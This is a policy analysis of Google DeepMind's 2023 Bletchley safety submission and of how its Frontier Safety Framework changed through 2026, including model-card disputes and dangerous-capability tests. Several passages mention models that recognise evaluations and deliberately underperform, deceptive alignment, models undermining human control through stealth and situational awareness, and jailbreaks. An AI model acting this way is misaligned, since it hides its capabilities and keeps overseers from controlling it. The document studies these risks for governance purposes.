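# Google DeepMind's October 2023 safety policy submission for the Bletchley AI Safety Summit

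## What the UK government asked for and what Google DeepMind published

In September 2023 the UK government asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before an international summit on AI safety. Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, responded on 27 October 2023 with *AI Safety Summit: An update on our approach to safety and responsibility*.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and was the first major international meeting on AI safety. About 150 representatives attended, according to the chair's summary published by the UK government. The summit focused on "frontier AI", the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

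Formal talks with other countries and AI developers began on 4 September. As part of that process, the government published five objectives for the summit, which ministers repeated to Parliament on 19 September in a written statement, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). One objective was to work out what measures individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer. The request to the companies, made by Michelle Donelan, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, served that objective most directly.

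The developer Anthropic notes in *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* that it also gave its answers in a letter dated 5 October, about three weeks before the public saw any company's answers. Six companies' answers appeared together on 27 October, the same day the government released its own paper, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). Google DeepMind was responding to a letter from September, not to this more detailed paper, but it may have seen some of the paper's content in advance because the government consulted companies while drafting it.

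### The nine areas

The government says it asked about nine areas, which it explains briefly on its page of company policies. Six of them cover promises that AI companies had already made in the United States in July 2023.

| Area | What it means | Promised in July 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | Decide in advance which risks to look for as models grow more capable, which safeguards each level of risk requires, and when to pause | No |
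| Model evaluations and red teaming | Test models for dangerous abilities and harmful effects, partly by playing the attacker, and let independent testers do the same | Yes |
| Model reporting and information sharing | Tell governments, other developers and users what a model can do and what has gone wrong with it | Yes |
| Security controls including securing model weights | Protect models from theft and leaks, above all the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Yes |
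| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | Give outsiders a clear way to report flaws, as software firms do when they pay for bug reports | Yes |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | Mark or record a model's output so that people can tell where it came from | Yes |
| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | Study the harms AI could do, share the findings and build tools against them | Yes |
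| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | Make it hard to use a released model for harm, and watch for people who try | No |
| Data input controls and audits | Check training data and remove material likely to give a model dangerous abilities | No |

The July promises are the voluntary commitments that Google and other developers made to the White House. Meta (2023) quoted three of them in its own response to the UK: to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. According to Amazon, the commitments applied to future models more powerful overall than any released at the time.

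The UK government thought these promises would probably not be enough. It put responsible capability scaling first on its list and suggested two further processes, on misuse and on training data. Google had already made public commitments in the other six of the nine areas, so the UK was in effect asking for a progress report on those. The three additions went beyond the existing commitments, capability scaling most of all, because it meant companies saying in advance when they would stop.

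### A menu with no enforcement

None of this was binding. The government described *Emerging processes* as a "potential menu" for a very small number of organisations at the cutting edge, and said it was not policy that companies must enact. The government did not recommend a particular combination of practices. It acknowledged that some might turn out to be technically infeasible or undesirable, and left each company to judge which ones suited its models.

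The companies' answers were no more binding than the paper. Google DeepMind replied voluntarily, and the government announced no procedure for checking what it wrote and no penalty for failing to follow it. The exercise did make the companies' policies public, and in the press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Donelan argued that this openness would raise public trust in AI models and so encourage people to use them. Ian Hogarth, chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's team for assessing advanced models, was more guarded. He called the companies' transparency "a first step towards providing assurance" that they were developing and deploying these systems responsibly.

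The government named six companies in that press release: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Its page of company policies also lists a seventh, Inflection, a start-up building a personal AI assistant. Inflection's answer, *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023), is dated 30 October. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, reviewed the answers just before the summit in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* (2023). He called Inflection "a late addition to the list" and left it out of his comparison.

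### Seven areas or nine

Google DeepMind says at the start of its answer that the Secretary of State had asked about "7 areas of safety and responsibility for frontier AI". But Microsoft (2023) wrote of "nine areas of practice and investment", Anthropic referred to nine safety areas, and Inflection numbered its replies from Area 1 to Area 9.

The letter does not appear to be public, and the discrepancy has no confirmed explanation. The letter probably asked about misuse. Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI (2023) all used the phrase "post-deployment monitoring for patterns of misuse" in their headings. The phrase is missing from the government's published list, and the three companies are unlikely to have chosen it independently, so they probably took it from the letter. Google DeepMind also tells the Secretary of State that it is answering "your questions on both areas" when it discusses vulnerabilities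 and misuse. It is therefore unlikely that the letter covered only capability scaling and the six July promises, for a total of seven, and that the government added misuse and training data later. The remaining explanations are a counting error or a letter that grouped its questions differently.

Google DeepMind covered all nine policy areas the government asked about. Its submission has only eight safety headings because it deals with vulnerability reports and misuse monitoring together, on the ground that the two are closely connected. Meta wrote only "See response above" under misuse. Google DeepMind may well have merged the two sections late in the drafting, since the submission's cross-references point to Section 5 for monitoring and Section 6 for security, and those numbers are correct only if vulnerabilities and misuse are separate sections. The government linked to the company's answer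 for each of the nine areas under *Policy Updates* on its summit website.

### "AI for Good"

The submission's ninth heading, "AI for Good", is not on the government's list. That section is a long account of what AI has done, or might do, for biology, the climate and education.

The submission runs to about 76,000 characters, or roughly 25 printed pages, in an unofficial plain-text copy held by AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and policies. The "AI for Good" section takes up about 17,200 of those characters, close to 23 per cent. The section on training data, which the government did ask about, takes up about 1,350, or less than 2 per cent. These figures are estimates, since AGORA warns that its copies may lack footnotes and tables, but missing footnotes would not account for a nearly thirteenfold difference.

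Much of the material describes Google DeepMind's own research. The company discusses AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the free database of more than 200 million predicted structures that it released with a European research institute. It estimates that this work could save science up to a billion years of progress and trillions of dollars. A later system, AlphaMissense, sorted 89 per cent of 71 million possible single-letter changes in human proteins by whether they are likely to cause disease. On climate, the company cites a weather model that helped predict Hurricane Lee's path ten days ahead, work on controlling the plasma inside a fusion reactor, and a 2016 project that cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by 40 per cent. The education pages are more speculative and deal mostly with AI tutors and help for overworked teachers.

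The submission gives more space to the project for cooling Google's buildings alone than to the training data for Google DeepMind's frontier models. Google DeepMind explains which sensor readings its engineers collected for the cooling project, what they trained the neural networks to predict, and how they measured the saving.

This section takes up a quarter of the text, which is a lot for a document about safety policy. Google DeepMind chose that length, and Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Inflection answered the same request without any such section. There is a fair case for including some of this material, because one of the summit's five objectives was to show how safe development would allow people to use AI for good around the world. Google DeepMind also opens the section by welcoming "the opportunity to identify areas where AI can help address policy challenges", which suggests the letter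 may have asked for this.

### What the introduction promises

The introduction strikes the same balance. It starts with the benefits of AI, which has helped scientists detect breast cancer, forecast floods and reduce the warming caused by aircraft contrails. Google DeepMind hopes for much more, including personal assistants and faster research, and calls this "the opportunity that we must keep in mind" while governments and developers work out safeguards.

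The risks follow, and the list is a serious one. Citing other researchers, Google DeepMind accepts as plausible that future AI systems could:

- carry out cyberattacks;
- deceive people in conversation;
- manipulate people into harmful acts;
- develop biological or chemical weapons;
- fine-tune and run other dangerous AI systems.

They might also help a person do any of these things. Someone with bad intentions could misuse such a model, or the model might cause harm that nobody wanted "due to failures of alignment", meaning that its aims do not match what its developers intended. This last possibility gets only one sentence, but its inclusion is notable in a corporate document from 2023.

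Google DeepMind also sets out what governments and companies should do together. It calls the July commitments a "meaningful baseline" and wants more developers to sign up as their systems approach the frontier. It points to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it had recently founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to agree on good practice, support safety research and share information. It backs government efforts to build up independent checking of AI systems, and says it is working with the UK's Taskforce to give selected researchers access to its models. It favours "proportionate and risk-based" regulation that does not stifle innovation unnecessarily.

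The government's definition of frontier AI included the best models already in use. In its introduction, Google DeepMind instead applies the term to "a next generation of leading foundation models" that it was still anticipating and hoped would far exceed the models of the day. This usage is defensible and closer to the scope of the July commitments, but it affects how to read the rest of the submission. When the company describes what it will do for frontier models, it is usually not describing anything it was then doing for the models the public could use.

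In the other passage, Google DeepMind sorts the government's questions into two groups. It writes that many concern processes "already embedded across our entire organisation", while others concern practices it was "currently building or exploring" because they mattered mainly for future models. It does not label each practice this way, so readers have to judge from the verbs. The company is reporting existing work when it "has" a review body or "uses" an evaluation, and describing a plan, or sometimes only an idea, when it is "scoping", "considering" or "exploring" something. Existing and planned work often appear together. For example, its current tests of language models covered content safety and fairness, while its tests for dangerous capabilities were still in development. Google DeepMind expected "to make progress in the months and years ahead" on the unfinished work, but set no date.

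## How Google DeepMind said it would review models and handle more dangerous ones

Google DeepMind's section on responsible capability scaling begins with a review process the company had already run for several years and ends with a scheme for future models that it was still "exploring". The government's question was mostly about that scheme.

### The review process in 2023

The process starts from Google's 2018 AI Principles, which set out seven objectives, such as building and testing AI for safety, and four kinds of technology that Google said it would not design or deploy. Google DeepMind quoted all four in its answer: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technologies meant mainly to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and anything whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The surveillance pledge left Google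 free to build surveillance tools that met those norms.

Google dropped the list on 4 February 2025, when it replaced the 2018 principles with a shorter set that rules out no particular use. The new principles still mention international law and human rights, but they contain no promise to stay out of weapons or surveillance. Google DeepMind's main review body has the job of helping to uphold the principles, so Google changed the standard that body applies without having to change the body itself.

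A central team at Google reviews new AI for ethical problems before launch, with help from specialists in fields such as privacy, security and human rights. At Google DeepMind, the Responsible Development and Innovation team also works with researchers to find out whether a proposed model, or an update to an existing one, poses ethical or safety risks. If it may, the team and the model's developers write an Ethics and Safety Assessment, a standard document that describes the model's risks and benefits, how they might arise, and what the developers plan to do about the risks. The team updates the assessment during development and sometimes consults outside experts, as it did around the release of the AlphaFold Database. Leading models also go through evaluations.

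The assessment and the test results then go to the Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior Google DeepMind leaders that had met regularly for more than five years. The council recommends whether to continue developing a model or to deploy it, and can attach conditions. Meanwhile, the developers work with other teams on safeguards. The council sometimes prompts new safeguards, and Google DeepMind gives its watermarking tool, SynthID, as an example.

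Google also has a Responsible AI Council, which includes senior executives and assesses new and high-risk issues in developing and deploying models. At the time, Google was adding checks on new models to its existing procedures for managing risk across the business.

The review process has named bodies and a written assessment, but it is unclear who decides. The Responsibility and Safety Council makes recommendations, and Google DeepMind does not explain who receives them, who can overrule them, or when a case goes to Google's own council. It also gives no example of a model that the council delayed or stopped. Senior leaders are well placed to halt a project, but they also answer for the company's research and products, so it would help to know how often they had halted one.

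### The scheme for future models

Google DeepMind thought the models of 2023 were unlikely to need more than this. For later ones, it was considering a spectrum of risk categories, each with its own recommended safeguards. The existing process would be enough for models in the lowest categories. For riskier models, the company might:

- protect the model with strict information security;
- track where it had deployed the model and its derivatives, so that it could withdraw them;
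- require an internal review before anyone extended the model's abilities;
- inform "appropriate stakeholders".

Under the scheme, assessors would assign a model to a category before training by comparing its projected performance with that of similar models that had already been through the process, allowing a margin for error. During training, developers would check that the model was not performing much better than predicted, and safeguards might already apply in some categories. After training, the model would get the rest of the safeguards for its category. Developers who wanted lighter safeguards could ask an expert committee to change the category after reviewing evaluations, red-teaming and other evidence.

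Suppose a company has four risk categories and scores its models out of 100 on general tests. Its models that scored below 60 are in categories 1 and 2, and one that scored 75 is in category 3. The company expects its next model to score 68. It adds ten points as a margin for error, which gives 78, and puts the model in category 3. Engineers therefore apply strict security from the first day of training. Halfway through training, the model scores 51, close to the 50 they expected, so they continue.

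When training ends, the company also starts tracking every deployment of Model X and reviewing any plan to give it new tools. The developers think this is excessive and go to the committee. Testers have found that Model X gives almost no help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the committee moves it to category 2, which has lighter safeguards.

The scheme's best feature is that it is cautious by default. The strict safeguards stay in place if the developers of Model X never go to the committee, or if they bring it weak evidence.

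This scheme is weak because it depends on a forecast. Google DeepMind accepts elsewhere in the submission that advanced models can have "emergent capabilities", which developers cannot easily predict before training. A comparison with earlier models is least reliable when such capabilities appear. The check during training might catch a surprise, but Google DeepMind does not explain what would happen next. If Model X had scored 65 at the halfway point instead of 51, its engineers would not know from this scheme whether to raise the category, add safeguards or stop.

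### The government's seven practices

The UK Government's *Emerging processes* paper divides responsible capability scaling into seven practices. This list is a good way to see how far Google DeepMind's plans had got by October 2023. The company did not write its answer to fit the list, so a gap does not mean it broke a promise. The table covers what it wrote about scaling, evaluations and reporting.

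| Practice | Status | What Google DeepMind offered |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before development and deployment, and keep monitoring | Present | The Ethics and Safety Assessment, with updates; tests for dangerous capabilities were still in development |
| Set risk thresholds in advance | Planned | Risk categories, with no boundaries between them |
| Commit to safeguards at each threshold, then assess the remaining risk | Planned | Recommended safeguards for each category, with no commitment |
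| Fit safeguards to the stage of development and deployment | Planned | Separate steps before, during and after training |
| Prepare to pause if safeguards are not in place | Absent | No preparations or conditions for a pause |
| Share risk assessments and safeguards with governments and other companies | Partly present | Public reports on risk management; disclosures about riskier models were only planned |
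| Set up internal accountability and external verification | Internal present, external absent | Internal review bodies; no outside check on whether they follow the process |

The government wanted thresholds defined by specific, testable observations, so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Google DeepMind proposed no thresholds. It argued, in its section on evaluations, that deciding what is safe enough is "a normative decision that needs to be taken in a legitimate way". This is reasonable, since a company should not decide alone how much risk the public bears, and the government itself doubted that any fixed set of tests would reliably catch every danger. But the government's solution was to consult outsiders, set thresholds anyway and keep refining them. Google DeepMind could have published provisional thresholds in October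 2023, as it did less than seven months later.

The safeguards were not binding either. Google DeepMind said it "may" recommend mitigations for riskier models, as part of a scheme that was only one approach under consideration. It did not commit to holding back a model that lacked these mitigations.

The government said that preparing to pause could include warning customers that they might lose some access to a model and planning how to limit the disruption. Google DeepMind's closest statement was that it is "restrained and cautious" when there is little evidence and high uncertainty. Its council could recommend against going ahead, and tracking deployments would make it easier to withdraw a model, but the company did not name any result that would make it stop.

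The government wanted outsiders to be able to confirm that a company was following its own scaling policy, but Google DeepMind offered no way to do this. Although it worked with outside evaluators and red-teamers, their role was to look for problems in its models.

### The Frontier Safety Framework

The plans became a policy on 17 May 2024, when Google DeepMind (2024) published version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The company said the "broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling" had informed the framework. Later versions refer to the UK's work more directly, citing *Emerging processes* in their first footnote.

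Google DeepMind (2025) revised the framework in version 2.0. Google revised it again in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) and *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). Rijo (2026) reported in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability* that version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026.

| Version | Date | Areas of risk | If safeguards are not ready |
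|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, machine learning research | Put deployment or development on hold, or add other protocols |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; cyberattacks; machine learning research; deceptive alignment (AI deliberately undermining human control) | The response "may involve" a hold |
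| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine learning research; misalignment on an exploratory basis | No hold in the section on response plans; review before deployment |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | As in 3.0, with misalignment and machine learning research combined | No explicit hold; no external release until an internal body accepts the risk |

All four versions rely on critical capability levels. Google's researchers set these for each area by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so. One level in version 1.0 was the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The company runs "early warning evaluations" meant to flag a model before it reaches a critical level. In version 1.0, it aimed to run them after every three months of fine-tuning and every sixfold increase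 in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in algorithms.

### From forecasts to tests

In 2023 Google DeepMind proposed assigning a model to a risk category before it existed. Under the framework, by contrast, it looks for dangerous abilities in a model that it has at least partly trained. Test results are better evidence than forecasts. They also distinguish one danger from another, whereas a single category for each model could group a model skilled at hacking with one skilled at biology.

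But the framework dropped a protection in the 2023 scheme, which would have kept strong safeguards on a model expected to be powerful until somebody showed that it did not need them. Now somebody has to find the danger first, and if testers fail to bring out an ability that the model has, the company may never apply the extra safeguards. Somebody might also steal or leak the model before the tests are complete, a risk the UK government had raised when it warned that even developing a dangerous model could lead to harm.

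Google has kept part of the earlier idea. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind said it would assess likely capabilities before and during training "where appropriate". In version 3.1, Google describes applying some safeguards throughout a model's life, including in training, but it does not require anyone to assign a category before training begins. Its firm deadline for a full assessment is the first external deployment of a new frontier model, with possible exceptions for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers.

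The framework supplied the thresholds missing in 2023, but they have since become harder to check. In version 1.0, one threshold was a model that could significantly accelerate AI research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, the example was doubling the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress, and one cyber threshold was a tenfold cut in the resources needed for a serious attack. By version 3.1 these figures were gone, and Google now refers to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and to "additional expected harm at severe scale".

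Some of the old figures were only examples, and precise numbers can give a false impression of certainty. But two well-informed people could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed one of the new thresholds, and the government had asked for thresholds that would prevent such disagreement.

### Safeguards and the end of the hold clause

Version 1.0 contained Google DeepMind's clearest statement about pausing. If a model triggered the alarm before adequate safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" the model's deployment or further development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. The second option let the company avoid pausing, but the clause still went well beyond the submission. Google DeepMind weakened the commitment to "may involve" in version 2.0, and the explicit wording about pausing is absent from version 3.1.

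If a model reaches a critical level, Google now requires its developers to write a safety case, an argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. Google says it will not release the model externally until "the appropriate governance function" accepts the remaining risk. This condition is much firmer than anything in the 2023 submission.

For misuse risks, Google requires these deployment safeguards only when it releases a model externally, so it can develop the model and use it internally without them. Separately, version 2.0 recommended a level of security for each misuse threshold, based on a scale from the research institute RAND. Version 3.1 raised the recommendation for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-government attackers. These levels are only recommendations, and Google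 can decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because it matches what other developers use for similar models.

Google may also consider other companies' models when it judges whether a release is acceptable. It reasons that if a similar model with few safeguards is already public, another one adds little risk. That is correct for any single release, but every developer can make the same argument, and then the least careful company sets the standard for the rest. The 2023 safeguards were not binding because Google DeepMind had only proposed them, and the current ones have exceptions that Google itself can apply.

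### Manipulation leaves and returns

Google DeepMind named four areas in 2023 for its new tests of dangerous capabilities: biosecurity, cybersecurity, autonomous replication and adaptation, and persuasion and manipulation. Version 1.0 of the framework included the first three. Autonomous replication became "autonomy", which covered a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. The company left out manipulation and added machine learning research.

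Google DeepMind's only explanation for leaving out manipulation was that its early research pointed to the four chosen areas as the most likely sources of risk. It may well have kept testing for manipulation, since Version 1.0 mentions existing tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, which were also outside the framework. But the framework did not define how persuasive a model had to be to trigger extra safeguards.

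That gap lasted until version 3.0, almost 23 months after the submission. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a critical level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. Google soon put it into use, and that November its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) listed manipulation among four main areas of risk. In version 3.1, Google calls the threshold "exploratory" and says that research on severe harm from manipulation is at an early stage.

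Autonomy was a separate area in version 1.0 but not in version 2.0, which instead introduced thresholds for models able to undermine human control.

### Do tracked levels bring back the 2023 categories?

In version 3.1, Google added tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for abilities that could cause "significant" but not "severe" harm. These levels call for proportionate safeguards. The 2023 plan similarly did not require a model to be extremely dangerous before it got extra protection.

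The resemblance is partial because Google has defined only two tracked levels, whereas the 2023 categories would have covered every frontier model. A model also reaches a tracked level based on what assessors find in it rather than on a forecast made before training.

One of the two levels covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that Google cannot rule out their "significantly undermining human control". Google DeepMind defined a critical level in almost the same words in version 2.0, so it has moved an old threshold into a lower class, though with firmer procedures. In version 3.0, Google set no explicit criteria for accepting misalignment risks. It now promises to periodically assess models that reach this level, including the risks of using them inside the company.

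The other tracked level, for CBRN threats, is closer to a real intermediate step. It covers the same kinds of attacker as the critical level above it and differs mainly in how much harm they could do. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a member of the research institute GovAI welcomes the earlier trigger but objects that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Without that boundary, it is hard to know which safeguards a model should get, as it was with the unspecified categories of 2023.

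The GovAI author also criticises the framework's new section on governance because it does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google DeepMind described the Responsibility and Safety Council in 2023, and in version 2.0 of the framework it named that council as one of three that might approve the response to a dangerous model. Version 3.1 does not name any of the three.

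Outsiders have become more involved in practice. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks. But the framework still lets Google decide when to involve outsiders. Google also promises to check at least once a year whether it is following the framework, and its own governance bodies will review the result.

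## What it said about testing, disclosure, security, misuse, watermarking, research and data

Google DeepMind reported more existing work in its seven other safety sections than in the one on capability scaling, because Google already ran large programmes in most of these areas. Its promises about frontier models were fewer and looser. Readers can use later documents to check two of them, the promises to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and to improve its disclosures about its models.

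### Testing

Google DeepMind tested its models at several points during development. The tests best covered systems that generate text or images, and harms that researchers had already studied closely, such as bias and risks to children. The company also had internal red teams for its models and products.

Google DeepMind described three groups that tested its models. Developers used tests to improve a model during development. Separate internal teams ran "assurance" tests and gave the results to the company's review bodies. They kept the questions from the developers so that nobody could train a model to pass. Outside evaluators and red-teamers looked for problems that Google's own staff might miss. Google DeepMind was vaguest about this last group, and did not name them or say whether they would see a model before its release.

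Google DeepMind was still "scoping" tests for dangerous capabilities in biosecurity, cybersecurity, self-replication and persuasion. It said the tests "may be appropriate" for future launches, but it set no date and did not promise to run them before every release.

Google DeepMind also listed many reasons why testing is hard. Models' abilities can improve suddenly. Researchers have many ways to test for bias but no agreed method. Models differ in how much text they can take in and whether they can look things up, which makes comparisons unreliable. Some realistic tests, such as having people work with a model in a biology laboratory, are impractical or illegal. Thresholds depend on value judgements about what is safe enough and which knowledge is too dangerous for a model to give out.

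The company also cited Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. For example, a developer might promise to release a model only if it refuses 99 per cent of a published set of 1,000 dangerous questions. Engineers could reach that score by training the model on those questions, and the model might still answer reworded versions of them. Keeping the questions secret helps, but developers can still learn over time what kinds of question to expect.

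Google DeepMind concluded that nobody should rely on evaluations as a failsafe. This sound advice applies to the company's own plan for risk categories, in which developers could use good test results to argue for lighter safeguards.

Its list did not mention that a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly on it, a problem that has since become important. Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon has a section on "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance" in its chapter on CBRN threats.

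### Did the tests for dangerous capabilities arrive?

The 9 May 2025 update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* has about nine pages on tests covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, machine learning research and deceptive alignment. The model did not reach a critical capability level in any of these areas.

In one set of cyber tests, the model had to break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro released in March solved 75 of 76 easy challenges, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google set the easy challenges at a college student's level and the hard ones at an experienced professional's.

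Google sets alert thresholds well below its critical levels, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the one for helping people carry out major cyberattacks at a tenth of the usual cost or less. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

For biological, radiological and nuclear threats, experts judged the model's answers to open-ended questions. They found the answers detailed and accurate, but not consistently enough to get a would-be attacker past the hardest steps. Google ran no such test for chemical weapons, leaving those to outside testers. The model card included only Google's own CBRN results, so readers could not compare them with the outside testers' findings. This is a weakness, given that Google DeepMind had said in 2023 that it used outside evaluators "to ensure independent evaluation".

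The card covers two of the four areas from 2023 less thoroughly. It has no tests of persuasion, which Google did not add to its Frontier Safety Framework until that September. It also has no tests specifically for self-replication, though it covers some related abilities. The model passed 2 of 5 tests of stealth and 2 of 11 tests of whether it understood its own situation well enough to change it, for example by giving itself access to a disabled tool.

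In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared seven developers' reports on their tests for dangerous capabilities. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, rated Google DeepMind's reporting on biological and chemical risks as moderately detailed and Anthropic's as highly detailed. It found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reported no tests for these risks.

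Google has continued to report these results. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the cyber alert threshold in February 2026 but stayed below the critical level, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's card by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' documents. The Argon report is more than 90 pages long and has separate chapters on CBRN threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to its headings, there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, though AI is automating some parts of it.

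### Disclosure

Google's researchers helped create the model card, a standard document describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. By October 2023 Google had published cards for several leading language models, including PaLM and Gopher, usually inside longer technical papers. It also gave business customers documentation about the models they could build on.

Google DeepMind was giving outside researchers structured access, meaning access under controlled conditions, to "one of our leading models". It hoped this would improve its own models and help outsiders learn to test AI. It did not name the model or say how deeply researchers could examine it, which makes the offer hard to assess. A researcher who can only type questions into a chatbot will learn much less than one who can switch off its safety filters.

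For frontier models, Google DeepMind said it was "working to evolve" its disclosure practices, for example by finding more information to put in model cards. It also expected to have different cards for internal and public use. There are good reasons to keep some details, such as the exact questions in a biological weapons test, private. But the company did not specify the minimum it would publish. It also did not promise to publish a card by the day it released a model, which became an issue within 18 months.

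### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It said the model beat its rivals on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins", and within days it made the model available to all free users. Fortune (2025) reported that by 9 April critics were accusing the company of breaking promises it had made to the US government and at an international summit.

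Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had said on 3 April that the release was "experimental", that Google had already run safety tests, and that it would publish a card when the model was ready for full production.

The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It had seven numbered pages and gave five automated safety and tone scores, all relative to an older model. Google said it had run tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, but gave no results and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the safety information "meager", according to Fortune. Google told the magazine that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

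TIME reported that a 17-page version with the missing results followed on 28 April. By then, the public had been using the model for 34 days.

The argument resumed on 29 August, when 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner on digital rights. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" its international commitments and, as Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported, made three demands:

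- define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible;
- publish safety reports for all future models on a set timetable;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did so.

The parliamentarians relied on a pledge from May 2024, not on the 2023 submission. Google and 15 other organisations had agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a voluntary text announced by the UK and South Korea. The signatories promised, among other things, to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and limitations and to assess risks before deploying a model, considering outside evaluations "as appropriate". They also promised to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments take part in assessing those risks.

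Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by the UK government's AI Security Institute and other testers. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it said that it had given the institute the model only after the 25 March release.

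Google can reasonably argue that its timing did not break the letter of the Seoul pledge, which sets no deadline for publishing a report and lets companies decide when outside evaluation is appropriate. Its defence that the model was "experimental" is much weaker. Hundreds of millions of people could already use the model, and a report published after release cannot help anyone decide whether to use it before the report appears.

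The critics have a stronger case on outside testing. Google's updated card mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them, and Google named some only after the parliamentarians complained. The pledge did not explicitly require names, but it is hard to explain how outsiders took part without saying who they were or when they saw the model.

It is also unclear how much of Google's own testing came before the release. In the first version of the card, Google said it had carried out its evaluations "prior to release". In the updated version, it removed those words from the sentence and added that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. The edit may be innocent, and Doshi had said that Google tested the model before releasing it, but Google could have settled the matter by dating each test.

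Other companies besides Google also published late. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool, and Elon Musk's company xAI had published none for Grok 4 by late August, more than a month after the model's release.

The 2023 submission played almost no part in this dispute. Google DeepMind had said only that it was working on better disclosure, so a late card broke no specific promise in it. The Seoul commitments were also voluntary, but they were specific enough for critics to quote.

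Google published far more about Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to its safety on 13 October. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a new model as Google's strongest. At that pace, a report that arrives a month late may describe a model Google has already replaced.

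### Vulnerabilities and misuse

Google had long paid outsiders who found security flaws in its products. Following its July 2023 promise to the White House, it extended this "bug bounty" programme to its AI systems. In August it took part in a public event at the DEF CON hacking convention, where hackers tried to make several companies' models produce false or harmful material.

Google DeepMind wrote that bug bounties in general "could" cover a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, or a new jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules. It did not say whether Google would pay for either. Google's bug bounty programme continued, and its later entry in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, grants for outside researchers and live hacking events. The entry also describes training AI agents to attack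 other AI systems.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum had "begun to scope a possible Responsible Disclosure Process" for companies to warn one another about dangerous capabilities. Some members had already found capabilities "in an area of security concern" and were considering using that research as a test case. Google DeepMind did not identify the area or the companies.

Google's policy on misuse banned people from using its generative AI for illegal activity, deception and other harms. Google used software and human reviewers to enforce the policy on Bard, its chatbot at the time. Users could report a bad answer with a thumbs-down button. Separate teams watched social media, news sites and blogs for signs of new threats.

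The company also cited AlphaFold as an example of how it tracked the effects of its work, reporting that more than a million people had used the database. This is a poor example of monitoring for misuse, because a user count doesn't show whether anyone is using the tool to design a toxin. AlphaFold is also a specialised scientific tool, so tracking its use gives little idea of how Google would spot a criminal among the users of a general chatbot.

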